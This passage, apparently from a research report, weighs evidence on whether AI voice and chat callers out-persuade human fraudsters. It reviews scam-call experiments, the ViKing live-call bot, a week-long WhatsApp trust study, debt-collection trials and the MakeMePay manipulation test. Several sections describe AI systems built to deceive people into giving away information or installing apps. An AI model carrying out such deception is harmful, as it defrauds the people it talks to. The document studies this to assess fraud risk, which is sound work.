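Language is a weak barrier to recorded calls. Almost all the Polish recordings came from calls to Poland, and an operation needs only one speaker, or a synthetic voice, to make a recording to play to millions of people. But a live conversation needs a fluent speaker on every call, which is why the centres in Tbilisi and Belgrade had separate desks for each language. An AI caller could make a difference to these live conversations.

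Relatively few foreigners speak Japanese or Korean fluently, yet most fraud calls to Japan come from abroad, and South Korea's voice phishing losses reached a five-year high of $317 million in 2024. Korean and Chinese authorities broke up one syndicate that had defrauded more than 1,900 people. Presumably these operations recruited native speakers, or people in the country placed calls through foreign lines. None of this shows that AI was responsible.

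This suggests that language makes fraud more expensive without preventing it. The gain from an AI caller is probably largest for languages like Czech or Danish, where a foreign call centre would struggle to hire enough speakers. One way to test this is to see whether phone fraud losses in countries where these languages are spoken rise faster than in English-speaking ones as voice models become fluent. The baseline should include live translation, because a human caller could use that too.

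A fluent AI caller would also need phone numbers, leads and bank accounts in the new country. Only 119 of the roughly 574,000 caller numbers in Infobip's data called both US and non-US phones, which suggests that robocallers build almost entirely separate operations for different markets.

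## Persuasion: how AI callers compare with human callers in experiments

More calls bring in more money only if some of them persuade people to pay. The size of this persuasion effect depends on which human caller the AI replaces. In the notation used earlier, with a label for each caller:

persuasion effect per answered call = (p_AI × v_AI) − (p_human × v_human)

Researchers can't take money from participants, so they measure compliance, which means doing or agreeing to do what the caller asks. Compliance is at best a proxy for p, and it is uncertain how good a proxy it is. It doesn't measure v, the size of the payment, even though most of the money in the call centres whose data leaked came from victims who paid repeatedly.

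Being persuasive is also different from sounding human. Someone may mistake a synthetic voice for a person and still hang up, or recognise it as AI and comply with the request anyway.

Most of the evidence comes from four experiments, three of which were mentioned earlier in connection with costs and staffing. The fourth, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people can tell AI voices from human ones in scam recordings.

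| Study | Participants | What they did | Human comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 | Heard or read one recorded call | Recorded human voices | Whether they would comply |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 | Took a live call while playing an employee | None | Whether they gave away protected information |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Exchanged texts with two partners for a week | University staff | Trust, and whether they tried an app |
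| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Listened to 16 short clips | The same scripts read by two people | Whether they could identify the AI |

None of the four measured compliance in live phone calls from both AI and human callers.

### Recorded scam calls

Heiding and colleagues recruited participants to represent US adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one of five scams. Two were about a MasterCard or Gmail account, one asked for a donation, and two were family emergencies, one involving the police and a grandmother and the other a sister in distress. The recordings came from six AI voice systems and from people.

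On average, 16.5% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they would comply with an AI caller. Because this figure includes "unsure" answers, it is an upper limit on the share who said they would comply.

Compliance varied widely between scams. The researchers compare the scams by odds, meaning the chance that someone complies divided by the chance that they don't. The sister scam, which used a cloned voice, had a compliance rate of 36.1%, or odds of 0.56. That was 5.33 times the odds for the MasterCard scam, which implies odds of 0.106 and a compliance rate of about 10%. The same method gives rough rates for the other scams, assuming the researchers did not adjust the odds for other factors.

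| Scam | Odds relative to MasterCard | Compliance | Compliance with a human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasterCard | 1 | about 10% | |
| Gmail | no significant difference | | |
| Donation | about 3 | about 24% | 32.6% |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | about 25% | 24.1% |
| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 5.33 | 36.1% | |

The human voice seems to have done better than average on the donation scam, where 32.6% of people complied, compared with about 24% overall. This could be chance, because the 4,100 people were split across 37 conditions, with only about 110 in each. Two groups of that size could differ by 10 percentage points even if the callers were equally persuasive.

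Heiding and colleagues conclude that some models, notably Sesame, earned ratings comparable to those of human voices and sometimes slightly higher. The comparison supports this conclusion about ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the models are equally good at obtaining compliance, since a study can miss a difference because its groups are small. An earlier example suggested that, for the larger of the leaked call centre groups, an AI caller would stop being worthwhile if it reduced takings by more than about 3%. A margin of 10 percentage points on a compliance rate of 16.5% is about 60% of that rate, which is too wide to rule out a loss that small. Pooling the conditions would narrow the margin, but would also mix good voices with bad ones.

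The design also favours the AI in one respect. Participants couldn't reply to a recording, so the AI never had to answer their objections, and nobody had to wait for it to respond. On a real call it might mishear a name or pause for two seconds before each reply, as the agents that negotiated freight rates did. A human caller might do better live, by noticing that someone is hesitating and changing approach. The experiment therefore compares only how convincing the recorded calls sound.

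Participants who heard the cloned sister presumably had to imagine that a stranger's voice was their own sister's, since researchers could hardly have cloned the sister of everyone who heard the recording. The 36.1% therefore doesn't measure the effect of hearing a relative's voice, and the request for help in an emergency may explain most of it. A much smaller study, *It Really Worked!*, came closer to the real situation by testing seven pairs of relatives or friends with cloned familiar voices and trusted numbers. With 14 participants, it is more useful for understanding how people react than for estimating how many would comply.

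Participants also rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed, and how they felt about the caller. The four ratings were positively correlated, but persuasiveness best predicted compliance, whether or not participants thought the caller was human. The researchers infer that the content and delivery of a call matter more than a perfect voice. This seems plausible, and the differences between scams support it. The correlation between persuasiveness and compliance is weak evidence, because someone who has just decided to comply will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. A more human voice may also help make a caller persuasive.

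Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, whose Llama voice model was in the test. This did not obviously help Llama, which participants rated significantly less humanlike than Sesame in ordinary conversation.

The experiment gives little reason to think the AI callers were much more persuasive than human callers, which fits the researchers' view that cheap automation is the main risk for now.

### Can people tell AI voices from human ones?

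Participants in the same study correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices but only 24.3% to 45.8% of the human voices, which means they called 54% to 76% of the human voices AI. Someone who answered "AI" every time would score 100% on the AI voices without hearing any difference, so the gap between the two rates of "AI" answers better measures whether participants could tell the voices apart. At best, they were 16 percentage points more likely to say "AI" when the voice was AI, and at worst they were 5 points less likely. Most of the 70.3% therefore reflects general suspicion. People who often used AI were no better at telling the voices apart than people who never did.

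Bhatti and colleagues isolated the voice more carefully. They wrote the opening 10 to 15 seconds of four scam calls and recorded each script in calm and urgent versions, using two synthetic voices and the voices of two American men. Twenty-two American listeners heard all 16 clips and labelled each "AI", "human" or "unsure". They were right 37.5% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the listeners did "reliably worse than random guessing".

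That conclusion depends on how the researchers scored the answers. They counted "unsure" as wrong but compared the result with 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. Someone who can't hear any difference, says "unsure" a quarter of the time and guesses the rest would score 37.5% on average.

"Unsure" answers explain much of the shortfall. The clip-by-clip results list the most common answer to each clip and how many listeners chose it. Given those counts and the total of 132 correct answers out of 352, between 40 and 71 answers must have been "unsure". Excluding those, listeners were right 42% to 47% of the time, which is close to guessing for such a small group.

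The researchers also calculated a standard measure of how well people can distinguish two kinds of signal, regardless of any bias toward one answer. It was about zero, which supports the more modest conclusion that these listeners couldn't tell the voices apart.

Listeners often cited hesitations, breathing and changes of tone as signs of a human speaker. But the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both the AI and the people. This usefully kept the words constant, but a person reading a scripted "um" may sound less natural than one who is really hesitating. Listeners described some of the human recordings as robotic or monotone. Experienced callers might have been easier to recognise as human, and two speakers are too few to represent them.

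Bhatti and colleagues did not ask whether anyone would comply, so the experiment cannot show a persuasion effect. They argue that people may be more vulnerable to AI scams because they cannot recognise AI voices. That might be true if people would refuse a caller they recognised as AI. But some listeners assumed that banks use automated systems, and one who was certain that a clip was AI attributed it to the bank's customer service. A victim who thinks like this could recognise an AI voice and still give the caller a card number.

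Adding a voice can also make a language model less convincing to some people. Several people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said that the AI's voice made them suspicious of a call, while the same words seemed less artificial as text.

Warnings may also make people more cautious without making them better at detecting AI voices. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes a study in which warnings about AI voice scams had little effect unless they explained what the technology can do. The fuller warnings made people less likely to assume that a Scottish-sounding AI voice was a real person, but no better at telling which voices were real. More cautious people should also be harder for human fraudsters to deceive.

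### Live calls without a human comparison

ViKing, an AI caller from 2024, spoke to people in real time. Figueiredo and colleagues gave the 240 role-playing participants some information to protect and some they could share. They divided the participants into four groups, which received increasingly explicit warnings about such calls.

Overall, 52% of participants gave away protected information. The share fell from 77% with no warning to 33% with the strongest one. If the four groups were the same size, each had 60 people and the two in between averaged 49%. The 33% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 46%, but the fall from 77% is still too large to be due to chance.

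The experiment compares warned people with unwarned people, all of whom talked to an AI. It supports the researchers' conclusion that warnings help but do not protect everyone, at least when people are playing a role. It also shows that an AI built from the commercial tools of 2024 could converse well enough to get information from someone who had a reason to refuse. This goes further than the demonstration by Fang and colleagues the same year, in which the victim cooperated with everything.

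The ViKing experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether ViKing was more or less persuasive than a person. ViKing obtained the information from 52% of participants. Its effect on compliance would be minus 8 percentage points if human callers had succeeded with 60% of the same participants, and plus 12 if they had succeeded with 40%. A human caller might also have done very well, because participants had no savings at stake and may have thought that the study expected them to be helpful.

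About 68% of participants found the conversation realistic, and 46% found the caller mostly or highly credible and trustworthy. Calls that seemed realistic were more likely to succeed. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the researchers disclosed the bot's true nature to participants. If participants already knew this during the call, the realism ratings measure how well the AI imitated a person, not whether it fooled them. The link between realism and success has the same problem as the persuasiveness ratings above, since participants who cooperated may have had smoother conversations and rated them as more realistic for that reason.

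### A week of text messages

Gressel and colleagues compared an AI with people in live conversation, though by text rather than by voice. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was secretly an AI that combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners spent a week trying to build trust, using an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

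Of the 22 participants who finished, 10 (46%) did what the AI asked and 4 (18%) did what the human asked. Participants also trusted the AI more on the study's overall scale (p = 0.007) and felt more connected to it, but differences in how reliable they found the two partners were not statistically significant.

The researchers call the difference in compliance significant, but the published percentages are not enough to confirm this. Every participant had both a human and an AI partner, so a fair test counts only the people who complied with just one of them. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six complied only with the AI and none only with the human. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split was ten to four, and the figure is about 18%. The true figure lies in this range.

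Another 10 people started the main study but withdrew because of the time it took or a lack of interest. Counting them as not complying lowers the rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human, and shrinks the gap from 27 points to 19.

A more basic problem is that the two partners asked for different things. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some people would try a productivity app but have no interest in puzzles, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the app. The researchers could have avoided this by swapping the apps for half of the participants. The trust ratings don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the AI had an advantage.

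The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as one of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in scam compounds, much stronger pressure to succeed. They conclude that the AI built trust better than "our trained human partners", and the ratings support that. Prada (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that the AI had outperformed real scammers, but no scammers took part.

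The AI's advantage may also have come partly from attention. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and many described it as a good listener who was always interested. A staff member with other work to do, or a scammer with dozens of conversations open, can't match this. But a human on the phone already gives the victim their full attention, so this part of the advantage would probably be small on a single call. It might matter for retention agents who call the same person for months, because an AI caller could be available at any hour and never get tired.

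Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, which may be part of the explanation, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so there must have been some recognisable signs. Participants had noticed some of them during the week, such as the extent of the AI's knowledge, and accepted its excuses. They trusted the AI more than the human, even though nearly all of them could tell which was which once they had a reason to think about it. This is probably the clearest evidence from the four experiments that an AI can be persuasive without perfectly imitating a person.

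### Better human opponents, and the speed of speech

A much larger set of text experiments shows how the AI's advantage changes with the skill of the human persuader. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss UK policy questions with a human or an AI persuader. They measured how far each conversation moved people's agreement with a statement, on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

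| Human persuader | Human's effect (points) | AI's lead over the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat even world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. But its lead over the coached debaters was half its lead over ordinary people. If fraud works similarly, comparing the AI with lightly trained university staff would overstate its advantage over experienced callers.

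The AI's lead also depended on how fast it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They found evidence that the unrestricted AI won by fitting more factual claims into the conversation.

A phone call imposes a similar limit. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the AI would need about two minutes to say those 294 words, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. The human could say 54 words in about 22 seconds, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed. When both sides speak, the AI should therefore lose most of its speed advantage and be roughly as persuasive as a very good human.

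This inference is uncertain because political arguments are a poor model of fraud. A caller who poses as a victim's bank relies more on fear and authority than on a large number of facts. In another of the experiments, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, a larger advantage than expected from the policy results. But the canvassers are presumably better at speaking than at typing, so the gap might be much smaller on the phone.

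The scam experiments also used older AI systems than those available now. ViKing used GPT-4-Turbo, and the models in the WhatsApp study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models probably reason better and sound more natural, so the experiments may underestimate what an AI caller can do today. This matters most for ViKing, whose separate programs for listening, writing and speaking added delays, and less for comparisons based on recordings, where listeners experienced no delay.

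### The missing comparison

To measure the persuasion effect directly, an experiment would randomly assign people to a live call from an AI or an experienced human, both starting from the same script and making the same harmless request. For the investment frauds in the leaked files, the human should also have a senior colleague listening in and suggesting lines, because new agents in those frauds had one.

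An experiment comparing AI callers with human callers would need to be fairly large. If 20% of people comply with the human callers and 25% with the AI, each group needs about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers have already run phone experiments of this size. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which 4,300 US adults discussed politics with AI callers. Whether the AI sounded male or female did not meaningfully affect how persuasive it was. The study compared AI callers only with one another, so it does not estimate how persuasive they are relative to human callers. Adding human callers would mean paying people to make more than a thousand calls. At ten minutes each, the calls would take under 200 hours, although finding skilled callers willing to take part might be harder than paying them.

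## How far experimental compliance predicts real payments

In the largest of these experiments, 16.5% of people said they would or might do what an AI caller asked. That doesn't mean an AI caller could take money from 16.5% of the people it phones. To get from the first figure to the second, one has to assume that:

- people who say they would comply, or are unsure, would really do it
- people paid to listen to a recording behave like people who can ignore a call or hang up
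- people guard invented data as carefully as they guard their own money
- someone who agrees to one request will keep paying in a long fraud.

An estimate of uplift also needs the human callers in the experiment to be about as good as working fraudsters.

All of these assumptions are doubtful, but errors in some would lead us to overestimate real payments, and errors in others to underestimate them. The best evidence comes from lenders, sales teams and universities that tested callers on people with something at stake.

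### From saying yes to paying

Debt collectors ask for money by phone and record both what borrowers promise and what they pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used AI and human callers to chase late payments. The AI sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. The lender introduced it in 2018, and the versions in the study date from 2021 and 2022, so it was much more limited than current voice models.

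For some debts, the lender chose at random whether an AI or a person would call in the first few days. Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower answered. About 44% of borrowers who answered a call from the AI promised to pay, 21 percentage points fewer than among those who answered a call from a person. The share who paid on the same day was also 18 points lower for the AI.

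Promises made to the AI were also less predictive of payment. Borrowers who made one were 13 percentage points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to the AI without promising. With human callers, the difference was 25 points. If the AI had obtained as many promises as people did, but the difference had stayed at 13 points, its same-day payment rate would have risen by only about 3 points (21% of 13). An AI could therefore match people at obtaining promises and still collect much less money.

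This calculation is rough because borrowers who promise are probably more willing to pay anyway. The 21-point gap is also somewhat unfair to the AI, because the lender counted a promise to a person if the borrower agreed to pay by the end of the next day, but counted a promise to the AI only if the borrower agreed to pay the same day.

Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. If so, this effect should shrink when people can't tell that the caller is a machine, which seems to be increasingly common.

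Questionnaires can miss such differences. For *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 people in eleven European countries read a script of a call with either a human or an AI debt collector. The predicted chance of high trust in the information was 84% for the AI and 85% for the human, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. From these figures alone, one might expect the two to collect about the same amount.

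The comparison with China is loose because the consumer in the script had contacted the agency to ask for a payment plan. The scripts also differed in hold time, which was ten minutes with the human and ten seconds with the AI. The shorter wait may have made people more favourable to the AI.

Even a sincere promise to a human may have little effect on what a person later does. In a study of phone calls encouraging people to vote, summarised by the research centre J-PAL, asking for a verbal commitment had no significant effect on turnout.

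### People who did not know they were in an experiment

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated scam calls to people who didn't know they were in a study. In March 2017 an automatic dialler phoned 3,000 staff at Arizona State University with recorded messages, supposedly from the US tax authority or about the university's payroll. Anyone who pressed a key to continue was asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers recorded only whether people pressed a digit, then told them the scam was simulated.

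Of the 3,000 people, 8.5% pressed the key to continue and 4.9% entered digits. But a quarter of those who entered digits then said the call hadn't convinced them, and a few people said they had given false numbers. Leaving out the unconvinced, Tu and colleagues estimate that the calls may have tricked 3.7% of the staff.

The rate varied from 0.3% to 10.3% across ten versions of the call. When the versions are pooled by topic, the tax calls may have tricked about 2% of people and the university calls about 8%. The type of voice made no clear difference. A recorded human voice may have tricked 6 of 300 people and a synthetic one 2 of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between topics fits the finding by Heiding and colleagues that compliance depended heavily on the story.

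The 3.7% rate may understate how easily unsuspecting people are fooled compared with survey participants, because most of the calls reached voicemail. If a fifth of the staff heard the message, either live or when they called back, then about 10% of those who heard a tax message gave their digits, as did 39% of those who heard a university one. These rates are no lower than those in the survey.

Paid listeners may therefore not be more gullible than the public. They may even be more careful, because being asked about trust and persuasiveness can make them look for a trick. People who answer unknown numbers may also be unusually trusting. In the voting study, people the callers reached voted more than those they couldn't reach, which J-PAL attributes to differences that existed before the calls.

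However, the callers asked for four digits, not money, and some staff may have thought the digits harmless. Tu and colleagues used recordings, so staff could not ask the caller questions. The study also shows why such experiments are rare. The university's phone office blocked some of the calls, and complaints led the ethics board to pause the study for about 12 hours.

### From 16.5% to losses per call

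The 16.5% applies to people who heard the whole pitch. The table follows 10,000 calls, each to a different person, from dialling to payment. The answer rate comes from the survey used earlier, and the shares marked with an asterisk are invented.

| Stage | Share who reach it from the stage before | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a call | | 10,000 |
| Answer | 14% | 1,400 |
| Stay long enough to hear the request | 50%* | 700 |
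| Would say they would or might comply | 16.5% | 116 |
| Try to pay | 10%* | 12 |
| Get the payment past the bank | 90%* | 10 |

Applying the 16.5% directly to calls placed gives 1,650 victims instead of 10, about 160 times too many. Correcting only for unanswered calls leaves 231 victims, so the answer rate alone accounts for a factor of seven. The rest of the overstatement depends on the invented figures. For phishing emails, Heiding borrowed a rate of 2.35% from online marketing. If that share of the people who said they would or might comply tried to pay, there would be two or three victims and the overstatement would be nearly 700-fold.

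Choi and colleagues' data support the answer rate. Borrowers answered 16.3% of calls from people and 13.7% of calls from the AI on the first day of contact, even though the calls came from a company they owed money to.

Actual losses provide another check. The average American receives about 7.5 scam and telemarketing robocalls a month, and would fall for more than one of them if 16.5% succeeded. At the median reported loss of $1,835, each call would bring in an average of $303. The example in the table gives $1.91 per call, while reported losses come to about 3.6 cents per robocall, equivalent to one payment of $1,835 for every 51,000 calls.

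Even the example may therefore overstate the fraudster's success. However, the figure per robocall is uncertain, and a recording presumably persuades fewer people than a conversation would. Kling and Stratmann found that automated calls before the 2014 US midterm elections produced three extra votes per thousand people called, which they describe as more than most earlier studies found.

In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of their experiment, Heiding and colleagues write that even a 5% success rate across millions of automated calls would transform the economics of fraud. This is true, but 5% of calls placed is very different from 5% of calls answered. If 14% of people answer, a 5% success rate per call placed requires 36% of those who answer to pay, while a 5% rate per answered call is only 0.7% per call placed.

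The overstatement is much smaller for operations that buy leads. In the larger of the leaked call centre groups, about 7% of leads made a first deposit, possibly after many calls, so 16.5% would be a little over twice the true rate.

### Real money and later payments

The canvassing experiment mentioned earlier measured real donations rather than stated intentions. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the professional canvassers did, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). This is good evidence that an AI can influence what people do with money more than skilled humans can. But people are probably much more willing to give away part of an unexpected pound than to send their savings to a stranger.

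The Chinese borrowers had more at stake. The median overdue payment was about $92, and borrowers who didn't pay faced late fees and a worse credit record. They also owed the money, so paying was often in their interest. A fraudster has to invent the obligation, though the victim may find it just as convincing.

The debt collection study also covers a much longer period than the scam experiments. The lender left outstanding debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently and moved larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above this limit. After a month, the share of the overdue amount recovered was 9 percentage points lower for the debts left with the AI, and after a year it was still about 5 points lower.

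Persuasion explains only part of the 9 points. Human callers phoned two to four times as often as the AI during the first 25 days, and after the first few days they made more calls to relatives and colleagues whom the borrower had named as contacts. But in the randomised group, the AI already recovered about 9 points less than human callers on the first day of contact, when almost nobody called relatives. Choi and colleagues attribute only 1.7 of those points to the longer gaps between the AI's calls.

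In that group, people took over from the AI after four days. By then the gap had reached 12 points. It fell to 0.8 points by day 30 and barely changed over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A first call from an inexperienced person, or at the weekend, had no such lasting effect, although even these calls worked much better than the AI's.

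A lasting effect of this kind could matter a lot in investment fraud, where nearly all the money comes after the first deposit. Suppose a human conversion desk recruits 100 people who each pay $9,100 in total, starting with $250. An AI recruits 110, but each pays 10% less after the first deposit. An experiment that stopped at the first request would show a 10% gain, but the operation's takings would fall slightly, from $910,000 to $904,000.

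The 10% figure is invented, and the lasting loss in the Chinese study was about 1% of what human callers recovered. The effect could also go the other way, because people in the WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues trusted an AI more than a human partner after a week of messages. An experiment with a single request can't show which of these patterns a long fraud would follow.

### How good the human callers are

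Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a person. When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient staff (a persuasion effect of about zero) and four times as much as inexperienced staff (an effect of plus 300%).

By contrast, Choi and colleagues found that borrowers whom the lender first assigned to callers with more than four months' experience repaid only 1.1 points more on the first day than those it first assigned to newer callers. The AI trailed human callers as a whole by almost 9 points, so even the newer callers did much better than the AI.

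The difference may come from what the callers were asking for. As Choi and colleagues describe it, Luo and colleagues' chatbot offered an attractive loan renewal and had about a minute to get an answer. The debt collectors asked people to pay, often over several calls. An investment scam resembles the loan offer, while a fake tax demand resembles debt collection. If this explanation is right, AI callers might be relatively good at recruiting investors and relatively bad at frightening people into paying, but nobody seems to have tested this.

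How a caller handles objections probably matters too. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an AI caller modelled on recordings of real sales calls. In blind tests on 22 criteria, it came close to human agents on the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuasion and answering objections. The tests measured ratings rather than sales, but they suggest that experiments with recordings leave out a part of the call where human callers have an advantage.

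Purchases also fell by more than 79.7% when Luo and colleagues' chatbot told customers at the start that it was a machine. It would then have sold slightly less than the inexperienced staff, who sold a quarter as much as the chatbot did when it didn't disclose this.

A fraudster's AI won't announce itself, but some victims may recognise it. If a share d of them do, and this has the same effect as disclosure, then:

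fall in payments = 0.8 × d

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, people were at most 16 percentage points more likely to identify a voice as AI when it was AI than when it was not. If d is 16%, the fall is about 13%, far more than the 3% that would cancel the savings in the earlier example of a call centre with valuable leads.

The true effect is probably smaller, because suspecting that a caller is a machine is different from being told so. Luo and colleagues also found that customers with experience of AI reacted less badly, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019.

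### When relative differences carry over

Laboratory studies can still measure uplift correctly when their absolute compliance rates are wrong, because uplift is a comparison. If people overstate their compliance tenfold with both AI and human callers, the ratio between the two compliance rates is still correct.

Let L be the compliance rate in the experiment and k the number of real payments for each person who complies there. Then:

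p_AI / p_human = (L_AI / L_human) × (k_AI / k_human)

The experiment gives the right ratio if k is the same for both callers. Some of the drop-off between the laboratory and a real payment cancels out, because people decide whether to answer before they hear who is calling, and a bank's checks on a transfer don't depend on who persuaded the customer. But hang-ups, broken promises and later payments may well differ between callers.

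Suppose 16.5% of people in an experiment comply with an AI and 15% with a human, so the AI's compliance rate is 10% higher. The table shows how this relative difference depends on k.

| | AI caller | Human caller | AI's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in the experiment | 16.5% | 15% | +10% |
| Real payments if k is 10% for both | 1.65% | 1.5% | +10% |
| Real payments if k is 8% for the AI and 10% for the human | 1.32% | 1.5% | −12% |

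The AI's lead disappears once its k is about 9% below the human's. In the Chinese study, people kept promises to the AI noticeably less often than promises to a human, so a difference of this size is plausible, at least when people recognise the voice as a machine's.

The defence therefore works best for comparisons between similar callers, such as two AI voices reading the same words or one voice telling two stories. It should also work fairly well for a short call in which the victim can't tell whether the caller is a person or an AI and acts before hanging up, as when a fake bank employee asks for a login code. It is weakest for a fraud that takes months, because the two callers' results could diverge at each later payment.

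Profit depends on the absolute payment rate, so even a correct ratio isn't enough to calculate it. An AI caller exactly as persuasive as a person could be profitable at a payment rate of 1% and lose money at 0.1%. Researchers therefore can't avoid the base-rate problem by reporting relative differences if they want to know whether cheap calls will expand fraud.

### Political persuasion and tests of manipulation

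Studies of AI and politics have had many more participants than studies of AI scams. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two papers, in Nature and Science, on chatbots that argued about politics. In the Nature experiments, chatbots promoted election candidates in text conversations, and the researchers measured how people's opinions and voting intentions changed.

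These results show that a language model can influence people in conversation, but that is several steps short of getting them to pay. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes when people have no choice about hearing the message. People can also change an opinion without spending any money.

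*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer by measuring behaviour. People who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Telling the AI to focus on information about the issue produced relatively larger changes in opinion, but not in behaviour.

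This weakens one possible argument for extending the results of the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to fraud. If facts change opinions more than behaviour, an AI that wins debates by fitting in more facts may not bring in more money, even if it could keep that advantage on the phone. But the donation result shows that an AI can also be ahead at changing behaviour, so at most, attitude scores are a poor guide to the size of that lead.

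*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies manipulation rather than ordinary argument. Its experiments in the US, the UK and India covered public policy, finance and health, and gave participants' decisions real stakes. They separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics (propensity) and how much it changed what people believed and did (efficacy).

A fraudster can instruct a model to manipulate people, so its propensity to do so unprompted is a poor measure of uplift. Its efficacy in the finance experiments is more relevant, but it measures uplift only when compared with the efficacy of a human trying to influence the same decision.

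In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI with no human participants, one language model plays a con artist and another plays someone who has just received $100. Squire explains that the payer has instructions to be rational about spending it. The test records how often the payer gives money away and how much. Schmalbach's *GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's results from early 2025, in which GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations and GPT-4o in 1%.

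The scores don't show that GPT-4.5 was 57 times as good as GPT-4o at defrauding people. GPT-4o was one of the two models behind the AI partner that got 46% of participants in the WhatsApp experiment to try an app. Asking someone to try an app is a much smaller request than asking for money, but GPT-4o's score of 1% would have been a poor predictor of that result.

A low score may also mean that a model refused to act as a con artist. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *Make Me Pay* does not count how often either model drops its role, so it can't fully separate refusals from failed persuasion.

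The payer's instructions also strongly affect how often it pays. The UK version includes a "guarded" payer, who expects deception and should give nothing away, and a "generous" one, who wants to donate as soon as possible. Squire's own test of a marketplace scam used the same models and the same scam for every type of buyer. When the seller went along with the scam, the three more trusting types paid in 87% to 92% of conversations, and the most guarded type paid in 21%.

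These tests can still be useful to developers, who have good reason to test a new model on people if it obtains far more money than its predecessor from the same payer. But a score from two models talking to each other has no known relationship to p, so it shouldn't go into an estimate of losses.

### Newer trials of AI agents

The Chinese lender's AI is old, so the size of its disadvantage probably doesn't apply to current voice models. The lender upgraded it five times during the study. The most important improvements raised recoveries over the first five days by 3 points, but the gap with human callers remained wide. Choi and colleagues found no sign that the better version did less lasting damage. However, the upgrades mainly helped the system recognise and understand speech. It still sorted what borrowers said into fixed categories, whereas a language model can compose an answer to an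 unexpected objection.

Some newer trials are large but compare AI callers only with each other. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised experiments with 123,946 outbound calls and found no voice that worked best everywhere. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price and the day of the week, which is a reason to be careful with scam experiments that use one or two voices. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a registered trial of automated customer service calls, compares AI calls that differ in their opening sentences.

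In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) compared voice agents with people by randomly assigning job applicants to an AI or a human interviewer. The Luohan Academy, a research institute, puts the number of applicants at 70,000. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, and those who were hired were no less productive. The trial shows that a voice agent can handle real conversations with people who care about the outcome. But applicants want the interview to go well, which gives them a strong reason to stay on the line and cooperate. The agent also only collected information and didn't ask anyone for money.

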